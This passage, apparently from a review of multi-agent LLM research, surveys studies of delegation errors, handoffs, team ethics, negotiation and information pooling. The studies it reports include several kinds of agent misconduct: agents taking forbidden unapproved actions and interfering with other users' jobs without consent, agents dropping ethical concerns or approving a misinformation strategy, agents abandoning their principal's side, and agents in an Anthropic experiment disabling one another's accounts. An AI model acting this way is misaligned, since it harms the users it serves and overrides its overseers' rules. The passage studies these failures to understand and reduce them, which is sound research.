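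In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found a real example of agents pursuing different goals when they asked for the release years of books. One of the books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, but the orchestrator, running on GPT-5, told its helper to find the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met". The helper correctly answered 2015 for the song. The mismatch arose because the orchestrator added false information, not because it omitted something true.

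These errors were far more common for books published after the model was trained. When GPT-5 delegated a search for one of these books and added what kind of work it was, it was right about the kind only 4–6% of the time. Across four models and four subjects, a single agent that searched for itself was 75% accurate on recent facts, compared with 66% for an orchestrator that had to delegate. On older facts, both scored 77%. Other faults contributed to the gap, such as helpers that failed to open a web page and didn't report it. Single agents also add wrong details to their searches, but they can see what they added when the results look odd.

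A handoff can also mention a condition without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which a reviewing agent had correctly found that an action lacked a required approval. A model then wrote a handoff for an executor, which chose an action without seeing the full policy. One handoff described the missing security review as a formality, and the executor asked to send the document. Executors never took the forbidden action when handoffs stated the block directly, but they took it in 60.8% of runs when handoffs left the approval for someone downstream to sort out. Sun and colleagues produced these handoffs deliberately, and their executors did not treat a caveat alone as a reason not to act. The figures therefore show how much damage a weak handoff can do, but not how often agents write one.

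### A role's own target

Dividing a task gives each agent its own goal. Reid and colleagues warn that agents whose goals are each sensible can produce a poor joint result, even when one organisation runs them all.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting proposals based on conduct that US regulators had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were software tasks: a sepsis program and a news recommender, where misinformation tends to attract the most views. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on business measures but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics scores were 0.48 lower in consulting, 0.14 lower for the recommender and 0.15 lower for the sepsis program.

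Transcripts suggest this happened because each agent could complete its assignment properly even though no agent was responsible for the ethical question. Consulting agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents assigned to financial projections or web searches did their parts without considering those concerns. These agents ignored emails from the ones who objected, then stopped emailing them. In one run of the recommender task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

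Single agents also refused more of the consulting tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in consulting. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, also scored the single agents higher (0.72 to 0.38).

The gap depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it shrank to 0.05 in consulting and 0.01 for the sepsis program but stayed at 0.14 for the recommender. Shen and colleagues did not find the same gap with GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team. The consulting ethics scores measure adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, so a client who cared only about the business brief might say that the teams had served the goal better.

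### Taking the partner's side

Agents that bargain for different people are supposed to keep different goals. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which an agent abandons its role and starts to mirror its partner. They paired 22 customer-agent configurations with three seller-agent configurations in hotel booking, car sales and supply procurement. Each agent had private instructions and tools and was told to maximise its own score. In one conversation, the customer's agent began writing as if it worked for the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

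Across more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model. GPT-5 echoed in 2–10% of conversations, depending on the type of deal, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 64–73%. GPT-4o's rate was 58% in car sales but 17% in procurement. The first lapse came at turn 7.6 on average, so a short test could miss it. A GPT-4o judge identified the lapses and agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time on a sample of 150 conversations. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

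Echoing is easy to overlook because the agents still complete the deal. About 93% of all conversations ended successfully, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those. A score based on completion would count every case they found as a success. The partner also has little reason to object, since the lapse may well benefit it.

The obvious remedies helped only a little. Models echoed in 32.8% of conversations with reasoning switched on and 37.7% without it, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue didn't solve the problem. Requiring each reply to state the agent's role separately worked better, with an echoing rate of about 9%. But that test left out the Gemini models, which included the worst performer, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of models.

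### A duty that belongs to everyone

In the team version of Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, a project manager divides the program into eight parts and gives one to each of eight coders. No coder is assigned to make sure the finished program is safe. Psychologists call the result diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act when others could act instead.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for two weaker models. On a news recommender, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12–17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's strength or its results on another task.

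Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team these behaviours could account for, averaging over five Claude models:

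| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught than by the ordinary team (points) | Share accounted for by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, written before the manager divided the work, set out the requirements for the system. It barely affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making the coders more cautious within their own parts. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy. On the recommender, this brought the teams to within a few points of the single agent for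 every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

Reviewing each coder's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the system's safety did not reliably close it either, and neither did requiring coders to pass concerns to the manager. The lead had both the duty to look at the whole program and the authority to change it. The remedies have a drawback, though, because a program that catches more sepsis cases also treats more patients and goes further over budget.

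### One agent for each user

Agents that serve different people can clash even when each understands its own user perfectly. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios across four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue of code changes awaiting release, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. They compared a coordinator (one agent that serves everybody) with teams that had one agent per user.

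In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers want more than the budget can cover, and each tells only their own agent how much their jobs matter. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and teams without messaging achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the coordinator achieved 32%, teams with messaging 12%, and teams without it 2%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

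GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A good group score can therefore hide that one user's agent has overridden another's.

Each user sees what happened to their own request, but nobody in the team is responsible for comparing all the requests. Claude teams of every size did better with a lead told to create the most value overall. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Stating a shared aim, which the agents had lacked, removed much of the problem.

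The coordinator serves everyone and also has every request in its context. If it outperforms a team, the reason could be that the team's agents serve different people, or simply that they lack information.

### A different goal, or only different behaviour?

In the flight example, rerunning the search agent with the 6 PM limit could help tell these cases apart. If the agent picks flight 205, it had the right goal but lacked a fact. If it mentions the limit but returns flight 422 and leaves the decision to the orchestrator, it is treating the limit as another agent's responsibility. If it ignores the limit and keeps finding new ways to buy flight 422 after the first attempt fails, its goal is probably a low fare.

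Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on 64 handoffs, most of which understated the original block. Executors took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the researchers restored the full description of the block, the rate fell to zero. This suggests that the executors lacked information, since executors with a conflicting aim would still have broken the rule at least some of the time. Telling executors to check for authorisation, without repairing the handoffs, also cut the rate to 1.6%.

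Missing information also explains some of the failures in Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, where one user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and one agent places the order for everybody. In team runs that ended in an order or booking, that agent had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in context only 47–67% of the time when it placed the order or booking. Agents honoured the request in 56–68% of runs when they had it in context and 19–36% when they didn't. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran them without the check.

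The clinic gives better evidence of differing priorities. An urgent patient needed an appointment that day, but the calendar was full, so the agent had to move a routine patient. Sometimes the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. When the Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, the acting agent had all the facts in 57% of cases. These agents often chose a later day instead of moving anyone. Instructions that ruled out alternatives to a same-day visit, along with two smaller reminders, raised the teams' success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The agents had apparently given too much weight to leaving the calendar undisturbed. Since a few sentences of instruction changed this, the priority may have been only a guess about what the clinic wanted.

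The sepsis results fit better with agents taking a narrow view of their job than with agents pursuing a different aim. Single agents caught 24.1 points more cases than ordinary teams. The gap fell to 16.8 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program and noticed harm, and to 3.9 after also adjusting for attempted fixes. If the teams had only lacked information, adjusting for testing and noticing should have removed most of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that agents stay within their assigned work, which is often what a user wants from them. Their analysis can't prove this, because they assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the testing and fixing. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, which could be due to chance.

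Echoing is harder to classify because the judge looked for language as well as decisions that fitted the partner's role. A customer's agent might write like a hotel clerk and still insist on the lowest price. A better test would compare the deals that echoing and non-echoing agents accept, using the score each agent was told to maximise. The role statement worked, which suggests that the agents could still recover their original role, so echoing looks more like a lapse than a new goal.

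In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately gave three agents different goals. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing work. The agents kept finding new ways to reach the same result, which a missing fact alone doesn't explain. But in many runs they stopped fighting for these goals once they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of them, the agents held a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers gave up the language they had been told to use.

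## Facts that no agent has, and facts that agents fail to pool

In the flight example, the search agent returned the wrong flight because the orchestrator didn't pass on the 6 PM limit. One more clause in the handoff would have prevented the mistake. If the user had wanted to land before 6 PM but never typed it, the ticket would have been just as wrong, but the agents could not have discovered the limit by exchanging messages. Someone would have had to ask the user or consult a new source.

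*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines a group as having distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know the fact. This distinguishes facts that agents fail to pool from facts that no agent has. The orchestrator and its helpers have distributed knowledge of the 6 PM limit if the user typed it, even if only the orchestrator read it, but not if the user never typed it.

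### When no policy can guarantee the right action

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for when an agent's information is enough. Call each way things might be a world. In a world *x*, some set of actions *C*(*x*) is valid. The agent doesn't see *x* itself, only an observation Ω(*x*), which for a language model is its context. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each observation. Heng proves that some policy picks a valid action in every world if and only if, for every observation *y*,

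⋂ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅

where the intersection runs over all worlds *x* with Ω(*x*) = *y*. In words, all the worlds that look the same to the agent must have at least one valid action in common.

This holds because a policy picks one action for *y*, whichever world produced *y*. If the policy is always valid, that action must be valid in all those worlds. Conversely, if the worlds behind each observation have a valid action in common, the policy can pick it.

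In the time-zone case, agent B has read "Schedule it for 2 PM" and knows that its own principal is in London. The only valid booking is 7 PM London time if A means Boston time, and 2 PM London time if A means London time. B's context is the same in both cases, so no rule for booking immediately can be right in both. B might be able to infer which meaning is more likely, but it can't guarantee a valid booking. A cautious action sometimes avoids the problem. If both principals would accept a tentative hold on both hours, the hold is valid in either case, and B can place it without knowing what A meant.

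Choosing at random helps only a little. Suppose *k* worlds look the same to the agent and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent chooses each action with the same probability in every world, so its chances of success in the *k* worlds add up to at most 1, and in at least one world its chance is no better than 1/*k*. If B flips a coin, it is right half the time in each world. This limit applies only to the worst case. If 95% of B's partners mean Boston time, B can be right 95% of the time by always assuming Boston time, but it will always be wrong for the rest.

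A hint raises the limit only to the extent that it helps agents tell the possible worlds apart. If four worlds look the same to the agents, the answer to one yes-or-no question raises their best guaranteed chance of being right from 1/4 to 1/2, and they need two answers to identify the actual world.

The same argument applies to a whole team if we treat its members' contexts as one joint observation. Each message depends only on those contexts and any earlier messages. So if each agent's context is the same in two possible worlds, the conversation and the final action will be the same too. Random choices don't help the team tell the worlds apart, since they carry no information about the world. Heng's corollary is that extra agents, roles or rounds of discussion add no facts unless someone observes something new.

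For A and B, one question would be enough, because A knows its principal is in Boston. But suppose A's principal divides the week between Boston and London, and neither agent knows which city the principal will be in on the day. A and B could discuss this at length and agree on Boston, but they would have no more evidence for it than when they started. They would need to ask the principal or check a travel calendar.

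Heng, who works at the company Tote AI, acknowledges that the core idea is old. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "perceptual aliasing" for different situations that look the same to a learner. Many impossibility proofs in distributed computing depend on a processor being unable to tell two situations apart. Heng adds the condition about valid actions and works out the implications for teams, tools and hints.

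### One hidden event

Heng's first study tests the limit with 40 tasks in which a single event decides the answer. Each task is a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to one shared setting. The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, must name the version now in force. The last event is one of three operations, and each leaves a different version in force. The model can read this event in one form of the task but not in the other, where the prompt is the same whichever operation came last.

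| Arrangement | Solved, last event visible | Solved, last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 at each level | 12, 17 and 14 |
| Planner and verifier | 40 | 13 |
| Majority vote over five attempts | 40 | 13 (of 39) |
| Tool that can't reveal the event | 40 | 13 |
| Tool that can read the event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 | 40 |

A random guess among the three versions would be right about 13 times in 40, and no arrangement without the missing fact did significantly better. The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, apparently because it was guessing.

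In a follow-up with 80 new tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each solved all 80 when given a sentence that named the current version. Without that sentence, Opus solved 13–21 and Haiku 0–6, although random guessing would have solved about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version in force before the hidden event, as if the event had changed nothing. This assumption was ungrounded, and it was false in every task.

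Heng designed the tasks to meet the conditions of the theorem, so the low scores were expected. They don't measure how often real teams lack a deciding fact, but they do show how much adding a reviewer, a vote or more reasoning helps when that fact is missing.

### Views that agree in pairs

Even when the agents have all the facts between them, they can miss a contradiction if they only compare facts two agents at a time. In Heng's example, three agents work on one beam. Design records its length in metres, Fabrication in millimetres and Cost in inches, and one of the conversion factors is wrong.

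| Conversion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design to Fabrication | 1 m × 1,000 | 1,000 mm |
| Fabrication to Cost | 1,000 mm ÷ 25 (should be 25.4) | 40 in |
| Cost to Design | 40 in × 0.0254 | 1.016 m |

Fabrication and Cost can convert a length back and forth any number of times and always get the original number, because multiplying by 25 undoes dividing by 25. The same is true of the other two pairs. The error appears only when a length passes through all three agents and returns to the first. A 1 m beam then comes back as 1.016 m, so no single length fits all three records.

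Pairwise checks can miss the contradiction because the agents' connections form a loop. Heng cites a result from database theory that pairwise checks are enough when the connections form a tree, such as a chain of agents or a hub that holds all the shared information. For conversions like these, each independent loop needs one extra comparison. The number of independent loops in a connected team is the number of connections minus the number of agents, plus one. The beam team has three connections and three agents, so it needs one extra comparison. A team of 10 agents with 15 connections needs six.

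Heng also found such contradictions in agents' work. GPT-6 Sol had to match terms that meant the same thing across several vocabularies for describing academic conferences. When separate agents each saw one pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 combined results had a chain of matches that equated two different terms from the same vocabulary. A single agent that saw all the candidate matches left no such conflicts in 40 tasks. A pairwise check caught none of the nine conflicts, but a check of the whole network caught them all. The agents removed 47 matches to resolve the nine conflicts, and average accuracy fell slightly.

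### Facts that stay with one agent

The agents in these examples passed on the facts they had, but agents often don't. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses a type of task from social psychology called a hidden profile. In this type of task, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the facts that would correct it are spread across the group.

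In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, but that a mudslide has blocked the trails. Each agent has one further fact:

- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream will release water in a minute;
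- a supply truck was heading to the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway up North Hill, which looked like the worst choice at first.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. The agents aren't told that their information differs. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts from the start. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups, 31 points below its score with full information.

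Human groups also struggle to pool facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that they discuss shared facts much more than unique ones. On three of the tasks, human groups went from 12.5% correct before discussion to 38.5% after it, and people with all the facts scored 60.4%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion therefore brought people about half of the way from their initial score to the score with all the facts, and GPT-4.1 about a third of the way.

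Li and colleagues tested where the groups failed by forcing each agent to put everything it knew into its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them all. The exact gains are less certain, because without forced disclosure Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on these tasks but 55.0% on the full benchmark.

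Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information helped less, raising accuracy on the three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 did not help. Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion. Groups of three improved by 35 points and groups of seven by less than one, though most group sizes were tested on only a handful of tasks. Adding one agent instructed to disagree helped GPT-4.1 but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

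Full disclosure is practical in the evacuation task because each agent has only eight facts. An agent that has read a large codebase can't paste all of it into a message, and some of what it knows may be private. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a short protocol. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 72.7%. The protocol probably works because an agent looking for a reason against the leading option is likely to find one among the facts that only it has.

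### More turns and more messages

*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more chances to speak help agents share useful facts. It used games in which two players each have private information, such as a picture or a table of records. Each player could send up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers divided the conversation into 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns should never hurt a capable pair, since the players can always split a long message into pieces, and should help whenever one player's answer shows the other what to say next.

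In most cases, the extra turns made no difference or made things worse. In two games where one player described an image and the other had to pick it out from a set, all five models did worse as the number of turns grew, mainly because they stopped too early. With 16 turns in one of these games, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average. In another game, the players had to find the one person who appeared in both their databases. Scores rose with more turns, but largely because the players had more guesses. At 16 turns, a program that proposed random entries beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on.

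In a game about which of two chess positions came first, the models accepted correct proposals far more often than wrong ones, so they weren't simply too agreeable. They seem to have been worse at working out what to tell and what to ask. Human pairs in an earlier study succeeded 86–91% of the time in a similar picture game, using about 60 words between them. The comparison is rough, because the people spoke aloud, had no limit on turns and chose from more pictures.

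Messages can also spread false information. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tested pairs of simulated robots on household jobs, such as putting a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then moving both to a shelf. The robots started in different rooms, and each knew only what it had seen or heard from its partner. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in control, pairs succeeded in 70.6% of tasks when silent and 52.9% when they could send messages. Success was also lower with messaging for the other two models, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large.

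The messages did prevent duplicated work. Sonnet's robots chose the same action on the same object in 94.1% of their joint decisions when silent, but in 1.5% when they could talk. The lower success rate doesn't seem to be due to messages using up turns, because it fell further, to 41.2%, when messages took no turns.

The content of the messages is a better explanation. When sending a message used up a turn, 337 of the 511 objects that Sonnet's robots mentioned were ones that neither robot had seen. Only 59 mentions were of something that the sender alone had seen. In one episode, both robots came to believe they had finished a job they hadn't done, and they scored zero. Talk can clearly give a team new false beliefs, even though, by Heng's corollary, talk alone can't give it new facts about the world.

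Some mentions of unseen objects may have been guesses about what the robots would find, rather than claims about what was there. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also report that dialogue made the robots' beliefs less alike, but their measure adds a mentioned object to the receiver's beliefs and not to the sender's. An invented object therefore counts as a disagreement even if both robots now act as if it exists. The lower success rate is stronger evidence of harm. The models in all three studies are now old, so the reported size of the failures may be out of date.

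### Knowing that the other agent knows

Two agents can have the same fact and still not know that they share it. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had models play a card game that rewards clues that only some players understand. Two of the players, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had read the same stories, so an allusion to a story could serve as a private signal between them. When told about the overlap, they showed awareness of it in their reasoning over 90% of the time. When they had to work it out for themselves, Gemini showed this awareness 5% of the time and GPT-5 10%. Gemini still used the stories in 83% of its clues, but apparently without realising why that might help.

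Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to show what such awareness adds. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, known that he was muddy and said yes. She must therefore be muddy, so she says yes the second time, as does Bob. If their father had said nothing, or had told each child privately, Alice couldn't have reasoned this way, because for all she knew, Bob saw a clean face and had no idea that anyone was muddy.

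The announcement made the fact common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Alice and Bob needed only the second level, at which each knows that the other knows, but some tasks need every level.

The standard example is two generals camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless certain that the other will too. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn." A can't attack until B's acknowledgement arrives, and B can't attack until another message confirms that the acknowledgement arrived.

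No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan could, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together, the receiver also attacks whether or not it arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needs the fewest messages. That leaves only a plan with no messages, in which B never learns of the attack.

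Halpern and Moses prove a more general result. If messages may fail to arrive, they can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become common knowledge without them. Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the delivery time is uncertain. If a message may arrive at once or a second later, each further level of "I know that you know" takes another second, so common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels, is never reached. A shared clock would remove this obstacle, because everyone could be sure that a message stamped with its sending time had arrived once the longest possible delay had passed.

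Computers and people do coordinate, usually because they can settle for less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define weaker states that practical systems can reach, such as everyone coming to know a fact within a few seconds of one another. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) instead revises the notion of common knowledge so that it can arise in settings where the traditional kind does not. The generals can make a joint attack highly likely, though never certain, even over an unreliable channel.

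Suppose each message between agents A and B has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. A proposes a meeting, B books it and replies, and A books it when the reply arrives. B alone will book if the proposal arrives and the reply doesn't, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%. If B waits for A to acknowledge the reply before booking, the risk of a one-sided booking is 0.99² × 0.01, which is still about 1%, because the last message can always get lost. If B instead books at once and sends the reply three times, the risk falls to 0.99 × 0.01³, or about one in a million.

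Neither arrangement produces common knowledge, but agents can schedule a meeting without it. They only need to reach the grounding standard in *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), which is understanding "well enough for current purposes". The ask-or-act rule gives a rough idea of when to stop checking. If a one-sided booking would waste 60 minutes, a 1% risk of one means an average loss of 0.6 minutes, so another two-minute check isn't worthwhile. If it would waste 600 minutes, the average loss is 6 minutes, and a two-minute check that removes most of the risk is worthwhile.

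## Agreeing on a plan and then acting against it

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, used a negotiation game to study whether agents carry out the plans they agree on. Pairs of agents discussed how to share resources, and in about one round in six an agent then bought something that conflicted with what it had told its partner.

### The negotiation game

In each round, two agents buy from a shared pool of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold (the names vary between games). Each has a budget of $18 and three private projects that turn resources into points. Unspent money is worth nothing. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both choose their purchases without seeing each other's. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the pool, the round is void and both score zero. A game has four rounds, each with a fresh pool and budget. After each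 round, each agent sees what its partner bought but not how many points the partner earned.

Yao and colleagues use a compatibility ratio, *M*/*C*, to measure how far the agents' goals conflict. *M* is the highest total the two agents can earn together, and *C* is the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. In a constructed example that simplifies one of their scenarios, the pool holds 10 stone, and agents A and B each have one project that earns 9 points for every 3 stone. Alone, either agent could run its project three times and earn 27 points, so *C* = 27 + 27 = 54. Together, they have enough stone for only three runs, so *M* = 27 and *M*/*C* = 0.5.

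| Stone for A | Stone for B | Points for A | Points for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (void) |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |

Joint efficiency is the total the agents earn divided by *M*, and a round is optimal if the total equals *M*. The equal split has an efficiency of 18/27, or 67%. Both agents would do better by taking turns with the larger share, since each would earn 27 points over two rounds instead of the 18 they get from the equal split, which looks fair.

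If B's project used wood instead of stone, both agents could earn their full 27 points and the ratio would be 1.0. Even with a ratio of 1.0, agents might still need to talk. Suppose each could earn 27 points from either stone or wood, but could make only three runs. The ratio would again be 1.0, yet if both chose stone, each would score zero.

The study used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Either the agents kept the same partner, or one agent's context was reset every round. Their projects either stayed fixed or changed every round. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash were paired in all six possible ways, including with copies of themselves. Each pairing played 10 games in each of the 12 conditions, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

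About 52% of rounds were optimal, 15.7% were void, and 81.7% of games had at least one optimal round. When goals conflicted most, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8% efficiency, compared with 63.7% for two Sonnets and 68.2% for two GPT-5 minis. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. Copies of one model share defaults, which is useful when two agents must book the same hour but harmful when both reach for the same stone.

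### What talk and full information can fix

The scenarios were not too hard for the models, because Yao and colleagues kept only those that every model solved on its first attempt when it worked alone and could see both agents' projects. Given this selection, the models' success doesn't show how well they solve such puzzles in general. The lone model's task was also slightly different, since it looked for the best joint result, while the game's instructions told each agent to maximise its own reward.

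Talking made a large difference. Yao and colleagues had pairs of the same model play without messages and compared them with pairs that could talk:

| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Void rounds without talk | Void rounds with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

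Economists call such talk "cheap" because it is free to send and binds nobody. It can help in simpler games too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models in repeated games with two choices and payoffs from 0 to 5. Letting each agent send one sentence before each round raised the average payoff by 0.4–1.0 points, depending on the game. It also reduced how often agents changed their choice between rounds, from 63.8% of the time to 18.9%.

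Yao and colleagues tested whether the remaining losses came from missing information by showing both agents all the projects before they began to talk. They used one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, over 120 games. Efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and void rounds fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. But the share of optimal rounds went from 52.9% to 50.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Efficiency can rise without more optimal rounds when a pair settles for a second-best plan instead of ending in a void round.

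A milder version of the same remedy was to tell agents to share their project details at the start of each round. In 20 games between Qwen and Sonnet at a ratio of 0.5, this cut void rounds from 28.7% to 17.5% and raised optimal rounds from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling agents instead to reason about their partner's goals lowered optimal rounds to 16.3%. These figures are only suggestive because there were so few games.

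### Settling for a poor plan

Some pairs lost points because they kept to an early plan. In games with fixed projects, pairs repeated the same purchases after 29.2% of the 339 rounds that avoided a void result but fell short of the optimum, compared with only 0.6% of void rounds. Both agents can tell from a score of zero that something went wrong, but they may not be able to tell from a mediocre score. In the constructed instance, agents that earn 9 points each from an equal split don't learn during the game that 27 was possible.

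Full information made the agents more likely to repeat a poor plan. In the pairing that saw all the projects, the rate rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. The agents apparently agreed on a plan early and did not reconsider it.

A shared history can help or hurt. When one agent's context was reset every round, the share of optimal rounds fell by 7.7 percentage points for pairs of Qwen agents and 6.3 for pairs of GPT-5 mini agents. Sonnet pairs did slightly better with resets, perhaps because they tended to use more of their messages. Resets also made pairs less likely to repeat a poor plan, which they did 15.9% of the time with resets and 40.7% without.

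Equal splits were another shortcut. Both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of these (6.1% of all rounds) were suboptimal, a small part of the 48% of rounds that were suboptimal overall. The agents rarely took turns getting the larger share. The agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next 16.3% of the time, and only 2.2% of games alternated throughout. With full information, suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, presumably because the agents could see how much reward they would lose by splitting equally.

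Agents also deferred to the first proposal. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other how much of a resource to take, usually in its first message, before it knew what the other needed. Sonnet accepted 44% of these proposals, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. The results of this deference were mixed, although Yao and colleagues regard it as harmful. When projects stayed fixed, 16.9% of proposals were followed exactly and led to an optimal round, while 15.5% were followed and led to a worse one. When projects changed every round, those shares were 14.4% and 20.9%. Deference therefore seems to be a problem mainly when the proposer's knowledge is out of date.

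### Broken agreements

Two further failures were harder to count, so Yao and colleagues had language models label the transcripts. One label, "misaligned mental models", covers agents that hold conflicting beliefs about the task and don't resolve them. In one game, an agent said that project_c needed 2 stone, and its partner replied that it needed 5 gold. Both were right, because each had a private project with that name. The instructions said that the other party's projects were different, but the agents argued as if they shared one list. They made the false, ungrounded assumption that the name meant the same thing to both.

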